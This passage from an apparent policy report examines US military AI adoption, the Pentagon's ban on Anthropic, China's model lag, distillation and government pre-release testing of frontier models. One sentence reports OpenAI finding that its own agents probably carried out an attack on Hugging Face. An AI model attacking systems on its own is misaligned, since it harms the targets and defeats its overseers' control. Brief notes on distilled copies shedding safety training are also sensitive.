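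The NSA's use of Mythos is the main evidence that the ban could have hurt national security. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the company announced the model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. The NSA received permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's network defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said stopping this work would have been "unilateral disarmament".

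Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. On 20 November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to a transcript relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out the NSA's work. He also said Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations, though Michael may have meant the company's ordinary terms.

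Supporters of the ban can fairly say that the system worked, since the military replaced a supplier it did not trust with other suppliers for general work and kept the one product it could not replace. But officials needed that exception only because a full ban would have deprived them of an important capability. In the spring, they evidently did not think any rival's model was good enough for the NSA's purposes, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may since have narrowed the gap.

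The exception also depended on who asked for it. Senior NSA officials could argue that national defence was at stake. A Navy office that had used Claude to write code had no comparable argument, and the Pentagon does not allow Claude for code writing or intelligence analysis. How much such offices lost depends on how well the replacements do the same jobs. The Pentagon has probably compared the systems while approving the new ones, but has published no results. Judging from the public evidence, the ban did little lasting damage to routine military work, but would have seriously damaged cyber operations if officials had enforced it fully. The best-documented harm is the uncertainty it created for contractors.

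On 3 September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 8 July, it said in published principles that its defence contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, the first two match Anthropic's limits. Yet the Pentagon put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and included OpenAI in the May agreements, whose terms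 allow "lawful operational use".

The details of the contracts could explain the difference. If OpenAI's bans only repeat what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, they add no new restrictions and would loosen whenever officials loosened the policy. The overdue update of the directive on autonomous weapons would then matter as much as OpenAI's principles. Amodei thought something like this had happened, and in a leaked internal memo he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But he was attacking a competitor that had just won the business his company lost, so his claim alone is not enough to settle the question.

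The other explanation is that the Pentagon accepted terms from one company that it had punished another for requesting. That would support Lin's finding that Hegseth wanted to make an example of a public critic. The full wording of both contracts would probably show which explanation is right.

OpenAI says companies should help to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Anthropic would probably agree, since Amodei accepted in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but the two companies differ in what they were prepared to refuse.

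### Who should draw the line

The labs know their models best, and they can set limits on their use long before a law or regulation is ready. But the limits differ from lab to lab, and a lab can drop its own for a large enough contract. If every lab had refused to allow autonomous weapons, a few executives would in effect have made national policy. When only one lab refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another, so the refusal mainly protects that company's conscience and reputation. An agency could also avoid these limits by running an open-weight model, whose maker has no say in how the agency uses it.

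The strongest argument for Hegseth's position is that the executive branch has the classified information and answers to voters. But it also interprets its own legal limits, often in secret. It can change its policy on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, and a future president could change it again.

Judges can protect a company from unlawful punishment, but the two rulings show how much that protection depends on which law the government uses. The judges have not decided whether Claude or any other model should direct a weapon or sort through Americans' data. The companies did not ask them to, and the April order shows how reluctant judges are to interfere with military purchasing during a war.

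Congress could set rules that bind every supplier and every administration. It could require a person to approve certain kinds of attack, restrict how agencies combine data on Americans, and say whether a safety limit that a company openly discloses counts as "manipulation". Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is an argument for new legislation, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But legislators move far more slowly than the labs, and a detailed rule about today's models could be obsolete within a year. A rule about who must approve a strike, or whose data an agency may search, would last longer because it doesn't depend on the model.

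## Whether rivals are absorbing AI faster

American officials who want agencies to adopt AI faster usually point to China, but they often conflate how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones with how quickly the two militaries put models to use. Outsiders can measure the gap between models fairly well because anyone can test a public model. They know much less about military use because China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of what it wants to buy and almost nothing about what its staff do with it.

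### How far Chinese models trail

Several groups estimated the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI in 2026. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, gave its estimate in the technical paper for its V4 model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap over time, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adjusts Epoch's figure. Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, gave their views to Colin Kahl in a summer podcast, Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Ahmed (2026) published a forecast in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models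 may fall behind*.

| China's lag | Who says so | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek | Its own V4 against the best released models | Sells the model |
| About 6 months | Baker | Her "best guess" | OpenAI competes with Chinese labs |
| 6 to 9 months | Chhabra | Anthropic's view, with no published method | Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants chip export controls |
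| About 7 months | Epoch AI | Average gap between public releases | Sells no models |
| About 8 months | CAISI | A suite of benchmarks | Part of the U.S. government |
| About 9 months | ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure plus two months for models U.S. labs hold back | Argues that the U.S. can afford to slow down |
| Up to 9 months | Ahmed | Forecast, citing chip controls and a crackdown on copying | Trade press |

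The lowest and one of the highest figures concern the same family of models. DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning and agentic work with models about half a year old, while CAISI used its own tests. DeepSeek had a commercial incentive to overstate its progress, but it did not claim to have caught up. The two American companies have mixed incentives, since a long lead reassures their customers and a short one helps persuade Congress to act against their competitors. Even so, six to eight months is a reasonable range for the gap between public models.

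Some widely quoted figures compare benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes for investors, found in October that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A small difference in scores does not mean a short lead, because the last few points on a test may take longer to gain than the first fifty.

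All these comparisons exclude models that the public cannot use. American labs have held back Mythos and the full version of GPT-6 Astra, so the American lead may be longer than it looks. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models, and that the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

### What distillation is worth

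Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy much of its ability. A lab sends an American model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Because the lab needs only the answers, the American company can lose much of what it paid to develop even if it keeps its weights secret. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites an early example from 2023, when Stanford researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Their model cost about $600 and, in their own preliminary tests, followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's.

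Chinese labs appear to do this copying on a large scale. Anthropic said in February that it had found 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported 151 million by Alibaba. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it has reason to want the government to treat the copying as a security problem.

Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead would be "closer to around 18 months". He did not explain the figure. By his figures, distillation shortens China's lag by nine to twelve months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, started from computing power and reached a lower estimate. American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP then used the limited experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's own, to estimate that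 distillation closes about half of that gap.

By IFP's method, each doubling of the American advantage in computing adds a little over three months to the lead, since a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If the trend holds and Chinese labs obtained enough chips to cut that advantage to eightfold, the lead would shrink by about three months. Chhabra makes a similar point about the need for chips when he says that a thief who steals the recipe still needs a kitchen.

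Both estimates are counterfactual, and Elbaum accepts that distillation's share would be hard to isolate. Baker, who also objects to the copying, said China would have very capable models without it. Chinese labs also gain from following American labs in other ways, for example by buying specialized training data months later at a fraction of the price.

Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers can collect by 90% to 99%. If so, the American lead should lengthen over the next year or so. If it stays near seven months, distillation probably mattered less than Chhabra thinks, or the copiers found a way around these defenses. For example, resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and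 a developer who uses Claude to write code can still see each action it takes. That makes coding, the skill closest to hacking, one of the hardest to protect.

For a military, the length of the lead may matter less than what the copied model can do. Once a Chinese model can find serious flaws in the software that runs a port, an American model's ability to find more doesn't help the port. Baker warns that copiers often reproduce a model's abilities without its safety training, so the copy will do things the original refuses to do.

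### When the access lag is longer than the lead

The U.S. military benefits from the American lead in AI only if its staff get new models before the PLA's staff get equivalent ones. Its advantage, in months, is the American lead plus the PLA's delay in giving its staff new models, minus the U.S. military's own delay.

Suppose American labs are seven months ahead of Chinese labs. An American lab releases a model on 1 January, and a Chinese lab matches it on 1 August. The PLA installs the Chinese model within a month, by 1 September. An American agency takes ten months to approve and install the January model, so its staff get it on 1 November, two months after the PLA got an equivalent one.

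If both sides kept to those times, the PLA would always be two months ahead, even though every American lab was seven months ahead of every Chinese one. The length of task that models can complete is doubling every four months, so the PLA's model could handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the agency's. If the agency instead took eight weeks, as the Pentagon did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would be six months ahead, and its model could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the PLA's.

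This calculation depends on how long the PLA takes to put a model to use, which nobody outside China has measured. If the PLA also takes ten months, American forces keep the full seven-month lead. Elbaum argues that the American edge disappears before the Pentagon can finish integrating a model, but he compares the Pentagon's integration time only with the time a Chinese lab needs to copy the model. He leaves out the time the PLA needs to put the copy to use.

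The U.S. lead in AI models gives the country less protection in work that involves no secrets. A Chinese hacker who can reach Claude through a reseller can use the public version as soon as it is released, while an American analyst may wait months for approval to use the same model on a classified network.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The best public evidence on the PLA comes from its purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The requests covered every domain of war and included tools to detect American ships and submarines and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting. The total includes requests for virtual reality,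 drones and factory robots, so it is a poor guide to how much the PLA uses language models.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek language models. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek.

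Two months is quick, but it is only the time to a request. The notice does not show when the unit got the system or whether it worked. McFaul and Bresnick wrote in support of limits on chip sales, shortly before a congressional committee discussed those limits. However, their examples are specific, and both writers say clearly that the notices cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

Others have found the same pattern with different counts. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months of 2025. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek that year (Taiwan News, 2025) and could not verify all of those that Jamestown had seen (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2025). Recorded Future, a security company, also judged in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has "likely procured"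 generative AI for intelligence work.

The PLA does not always ask for the best model. In May 2025, one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion. A smaller model is cheaper and may be good enough, but a unit using one is further behind the American frontier than published estimates suggest. The request was also small, similar in scale to the 28 chips that U.S. Central Command had for classified work that year.

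In its annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The Cipher Brief adds that the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February. A listing is an official finding that a company has military ties, but it does not show which models soldiers use or how fast China's military is adopting AI. The 2030 aim isn't evidence of speed either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks Americans who say China is winning often mistake its stated ambitions for achievements.

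Chinese analysts sometimes describe the U.S. military as the faster adopter of AI. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) presents it as deploying commercial AI rapidly, and cites the head of the CDAO as saying that Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. No public evidence shows the PLA using AI in combat on a similar scale, but the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had no comparable opportunity.

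### Whether Beijing can simply give orders

The Cipher Brief claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", whereas the United States has to pass a bill first. The claim about the United States is wrong, since the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May without a new law.

China's purchasing records don't fit very well with the idea that its government can simply order its best companies to serve the army. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted 3,789 bidders, 1,560 of which won at least one contract. Companies compete for this work because it can pay better than civilian sales, bring subsidies and lead to private contracts. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average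 of about $256,000 each. If the government could simply order companies to do this work, it would have less need to advertise thousands of small contracts.

The PLA has widened its choice of suppliers. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But 11 of the 15 largest winners were state-owned companies or institutions with ties to the defence sector, and newer firms still face barriers. Like the Pentagon, China has trouble helping new suppliers compete with established ones, but it is having some success.

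These are only the public contracts. Beijing may give its leading labs secret orders, and Chinese companies have legal obligations to the state that American companies do not. No public record shows a Chinese lab refusing a military use, as Anthropic did. The PLA can also use DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's cooperation, since any contractor can download and install them. American agencies can do the same with American open-weight models, though these have usually been weaker than the closed ones.

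Beijing's control over companies can also slow them down. Washington cleared about 10 Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reported that none had arrived, because Beijing was steering its companies away from them to protect domestic chipmakers. That policy may benefit China in the long run, but for now it leaves Chinese labs short of the advanced chips they say they lack most.

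### The Chinese military's own obstacles

Probasco and colleagues found that China's military wants AI decision-support systems, which recommend targets or plans, partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could backfire, because an officer who struggles to plan an operation will probably also struggle to notice when the software has planned it badly.

China's big state defence companies have had trouble developing AI, so the PLA turned to commercial suppliers. Hundreds of small contracts let it try many ideas cheaply, but could leave it with tools that don't work together, a problem the Pentagon spent years trying to fix with Maven. The PLA asks for Chinese technology in many of its procurement notices, but some units keep requesting Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export. Units that have to choose between approved chips and better ones face delays.

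This evidence suggests that the PLA and the American military have similar difficulties with data, suppliers and computing, and that China's political system does not remove them. It does not show that the PLA is slower to absorb AI.

### Lessons from Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine provides some of the best evidence that a poorer military can adopt AI faster. In the U.S. Army War College's journal, Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western governments put testing and legal compliance first. Russia improves weapons by using them in battle. China, in his view, combines commercial technology with fast deployment.

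Ruzic's main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. One costs $30,000 to $35,000, and trackers had recorded about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. When operators report that the drone lacks range or explosive power, its maker responds within weeks. He argues that sanctions forced Russia to accept rough weapons, test them in combat and fix them quickly, while richer Western militaries could wait for better ones.

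The evidence of rapid adaptation is good, but it doesn't show that scarcity was the cause. Russia was also at war, which gives any army a reason to hurry. Ukraine adapted just as fast with Western money and components. Ruzic says that China has plentiful resources and still moves quickly, which would mean that speed doesn't require scarcity. He acknowledges that he inferred the Chinese model from outward signs, because China's institutions are opaque, and that no country could copy Ukraine's system in peacetime. The reported 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet drone is a Russian claim.

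The lesson applies only partly to language models. When a Lancet misses, its operator sees the failure and can tell the manufacturer that day. But a model that leaves a key sentence out of an intelligence summary may mislead people for weeks before anyone notices, so its makers learn less from its use in the field. Shortages also have different effects. Russia could build cheaper drones in larger numbers, but an army short of chips must give fewer people access to a model or give them a smaller one.

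Scarce computing power has pushed Chinese labs to make efficient models that run on domestic chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, because labs with more computing power can run more experiments and copy efficient methods once others publish them.

Ruzic's argument holds better for how developers and users work together. A software team that sits with a unit will learn about problems sooner than one that waits for a formal report, and Hetrick's team did this at Fort Campbell without the pressure of a war. The PLA's short contracts could help suppliers learn in the same way, but only if units tell them what failed.

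Constraint may also help the PLA at the front, where an enemy will try to cut communications. When connections fail, a small model on a laptop is more useful than a better one in a distant data centre. The PLA has access to many small Chinese open-weight models, while the U.S. Army's Project ARIA, which aims to build AI that works without a reliable connection, was still at an early stage this spring. The U.S. lead in frontier models might matter little here.

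### What public sources cannot answer

Public sources don't show whether the PLA or the American military is absorbing language models faster. The PLA has published no figure comparable to the Pentagon's count of GenAI.mil users, and no data on how long a Chinese model takes to reach a classified network. Its procurement notices show what units requested and sometimes who won the contract, but seldom whether the supplier delivered, which version it installed, or whether anyone still used the product a year later. The most sensitive purchases are secret. The public record is therefore consistent with the PLA being well behind the American military, or ahead of it in a few important jobs.

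The Pentagon has not published which model versions run on its classified networks either. Comparing its user counts with the PLA's procurement requests doesn't show which military is absorbing AI faster, because the counts only measure how many people logged in and the requested tools may never have been delivered.

The Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their findings.

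## Closer ties between labs and government

An agency that starts its security paperwork on the day of a model's public release will get the model later than the public does. Several proposals would let agencies start sooner by tying them more closely to the labs, through arrangements ranging from information exchange to government ownership. By late 2026 the Trump administration had begun to set up the looser arrangements, nearly all of them voluntary. These arrangements would mainly shorten access lag, and would help absorption only if agencies used the extra time to prepare their data and staff.

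### Sharing information and protecting the labs

At a minimum, labs can tell officials what their models can do and who is trying to misuse them. Officials would learn about new abilities sooner, though analysts would not get the models any faster. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* describes two existing channels. One is an industry partnership run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The other is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that could act as a single point of contact for security agencies.

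Labs that exchange release schedules and capability forecasts may break antitrust law, because they are competitors. Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* proposes a private clearinghouse that would collect findings from labs that "cannot legally exchange" them and pass them to officials. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose using the Defense Production Act instead. Section 708 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Frazier and Rozenshtein also want a quarterly survey of the labs under section 705, covering models that the companies use only internally. Companies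 must answer such surveys, so this would be one of the few compulsory measures proposed.

However, a lab can share only what it knows. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The government can also help companies protect their technology from theft, including by distillation. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with "willing" companies for this purpose. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet employees, strengthen data centres and do security research that companies cannot do alone. They may also run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system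 to find its weaknesses. No agency appears to have said publicly whether it met the deadline or which companies agreed to take part.

This help could shorten access lag, particularly for new suppliers, because classified work requires vetted staff and secure buildings. Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months. A lab that already has its clearance would gain protection from theft but would probably not deliver its next model any sooner.

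### Testing before release

The Commerce Department has had agreements since 2024 to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) reports that the department announced similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI this year, but soon took the web page down.

Trump set up a second system in an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It would work roughly as follows:

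- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides.
- If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

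The order rules out compulsory licensing or pre-release approval. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reported in *Locked Down* in August that the administration had refused to publish the framework. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director would not say which companies had joined. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models may go well beyond the order, which applies only to models that pass a threshold for cyber ability. A model unusually good at biology or intelligence analysis might not be covered.

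The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find a model's dangers. The order also provides no new money.

Testing of this kind would bring a model to analysts sooner only if agencies reused the results. The NSA is measuring what a model could do to a network, while the official who grants an authority to operate checks whether a particular installation protects its data. The two reviews overlap on one important question, whether a model stays within its instructions. An agency that received the NSA's findings on release day could skip some of its own tests, but the order does not require the NSA to share those findings.

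### A head start for agencies

The June order provides for staggered access, in which a company releases a model first to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to everyone else. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos. It first shared the model with roughly 50 large companies, the chairman of a House subcommittee said at a June hearing, transcribed in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

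A head start helps an agency most if it can already install models quickly. The table assumes the agency begins approval work the day it receives the model.

| Time the agency needs | Lag after public release, no head start | With a 30-day head start | With 30 days more while trusted partners have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days (Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil) | 56 days | 26 days | None |
| 120 days (mid-range for an authority to operate, by Courtney's figures) | 120 days | 90 days | 60 days |
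| 203 days (ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, from announcement) | 203 days | 173 days | 143 days |

A 30-day head start would have cut the lag for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56 days to 26, within Hegseth's target. But if the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, the newest model could still do tasks about 1.2 times as long as the agency's model could, down from about 1.4 times. So small an improvement for the agency hardly justifies delaying a product, except perhaps for cyber teams.

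The order may not allow even that much, because it gives the government access subject to restrictions on "use", which could limit officials to testing. Companies also keep changing a model until they release it, so an agency that approved an early version would have to check the final one.

How much a 30-day wait would hurt a company depends on whether its competitors wait too. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If every lab held every model for 30 days, releases would come a month later, but each model would still be its maker's newest for about 49 days. If one lab refused to wait, it would gain 30 days on the others, more than half of a release cycle.

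Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and each new model raises its revenue by 5%. A 30-day delay would cost it about $205 million per model, slightly more than the maximum value of each agreement the Pentagon signed with four leading labs in July 2025. With one release every 49 days, the delays would cost about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of revenue. The true cost could be far lower, since companies already spend weeks testing models and the government's 30 days could overlap with that testing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden's advice to clients, suggests that developers consider whether to build the 30 days into their release schedules.

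Longer exclusive access would cost companies much more. Chinese public models trail American ones by about seven months, so if a company reserved a model for the government for that long, a Chinese lab might start selling an equivalent first. Exclusivity would make sense for a version with fewer safeguards, which the company would not sell to the public anyway. The NSA's use of Mythos comes close to this.

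A head start is of little use on the most secret networks until agencies know how to run the models there safely. An internal task force at the NSA and Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations, is studying that problem, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which places technical specialists in government. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which should make it easier to apply the results.

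### Officials and evaluators inside the companies

A liaison officer at a lab could save an agency time without delaying anyone's release. The officer could find out months ahead how much computing power the next model would need, so the agency could reserve chips. The lab's engineers could explain its security design early enough for the agency to start the approval documents. The officer could also try the agency's own tasks on early versions and report problems, such as a refusal to discuss weapons in an intelligence report.

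Google's work on approvals for GenAI.mil suggests that starting approvals early saves time, but OpenAI would have had to do the work of a first installation even with a liaison officer.

Hosting a military or intelligence officer would cost a lab little money. The larger concern is the risk to its secrets, because competitors would pay for information such as its release plans. The lab might reasonably insist that, for a year or two after leaving, the officer not work for a competitor or take a job buying from one. Some employees would also object to the officer's presence.

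The armed services already send officers to work in companies for about a year through Training with Industry. Bringing lab staff into government is harder. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that the main law on staff exchanges excludes for-profit companies, and therefore the frontier labs. In June 2025 the Army Reserve took another route by commissioning four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil, as part-time lieutenant colonels.

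In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that labs embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). These evaluators would look for dangerous behaviour and would have no duty to help an agency install anything, but they could save agencies some testing if the labs let them share their findings.

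### What binds a company

Most of the new measures bind officials and leave the companies free to refuse.

| Measure | Date (2026) | What agencies must do | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI security | 2 June | Design classified tests and a voluntary framework by 1 August | Nothing |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | 5 June | Form security partnerships by 3 October | Nothing |
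| Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Enforce it | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing | Nothing enforceable |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Report to the president within 120 days | Nothing |

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI accord with Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. One aim is to stop models from hacking into systems on their own. Each company works with its own auditor rather than a common government-appointed one, and the accord sets no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify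 these steps" in law later, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord does little to speed up agencies' access. Under its four layers, auditors report to the company's board, and the accord does not provide for sending their findings to the government. Microsoft and Amazon, which host models for many government customers, are not among the six signatories.

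Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the group will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and hacks and how they could respond better under existing powers. The group's first report should recommend what role the government ought to play and is due within 120 days, which would be around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

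The force could still affect access because of who leads it. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies and Michael oversees the CDAO, so together they could tell most of the national security enterprise to accept one set of test results. Ferguson is the FTC chairman, who would have a required role in Frazier and Rozenshtein's antitrust exemption. No public account of the force's charter gives it any of these jobs.

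The export-control directive shows how quickly voluntary cooperation can turn into compulsion. Ten days after Trump's order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all its customers (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Officials later lifted the restriction.

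A lab is free to deny the government early access to its models, but it must consider that the same government buys its products, controls its exports and can designate it a supply-chain risk. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), advice from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form". The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives already believe officials expect to see advanced models early.

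### Who depends on whom

Closer ties could leave the government dependent on a few suppliers. Only large companies can afford cleared staff and secure buildings and withstand a month's delay on each model, so officials would get to know those companies best and might write requirements that suit them. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress judge any new AI policy partly by whether officials could easily misuse it, for example by "concentrating power in a small set of companies" (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

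Testing partly reduces agencies' dependence on the labs. An agency that tests five labs' models before release can compare them itself and rely less on salespeople's claims. The shared exchanges of data and models that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 would also make it easier to replace one model with another. Liaison officers probably carry more risk of dependence than testing does, since an officer who spends two years at one lab will naturally come to see problems as the lab's staff do. Agencies could limit this risk by rotating officers and keeping them out of purchasing decisions.

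The labs might also become dependent on the state. Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, but fears that control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to an earlier plan because it would have given the NSA first access and in effect required the agency's approval before release. Trump answered part of that objection by ruling out mandatory approval in the final order. The government can still put pressure on labs in other ways, so their protection depends largely on officials' restraint and the courts. Leicht proposes designing security measures that don't put all the power in one place.

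The effect on China is harder to manage. The Cairo Review argues that as American labs move closer to the security agencies, Beijing has more reason to treat them as part of a national security project and to pull its own labs closer in response.

### Testing a model and wanting to use it

The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and these jobs can conflict. If the agency wants a model for offensive work, it might be slow to tell the developer about weaknesses it can exploit, or might call the model "covered" partly to keep it scarce. The NSA previously kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use in spying. Hackers leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

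OpenAI wants a civilian agency to run the evaluations. In its June blueprint, the company proposed strengthening CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and making it the government's main tester (analysed in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Trump gave the department only a consulting role in the June order and did not mention it in NSPM-11.

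The case for the NSA is that it knows most about how attackers work and can test models against secret methods that CAISI's staff may never see. The America First Policy Institute argues that only the federal government can assess models thoroughly for national security purposes, which supports either agency. Horizon says the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. A sensible division would have the NSA write and run the classified cyber tests while CAISI dealt with developers and had access to the results, so that an agency with no stake in using the models would know what the NSA had found.

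The same conflict exists at the Pentagon in a milder form. Michael is responsible for rapid adoption and also helps lead the force that will advise Trump on oversight. His push for adoption may make him more willing to overlook a model's faults, but he also has good reason to find them before soldiers use it.

### Secrecy, favourites and allies

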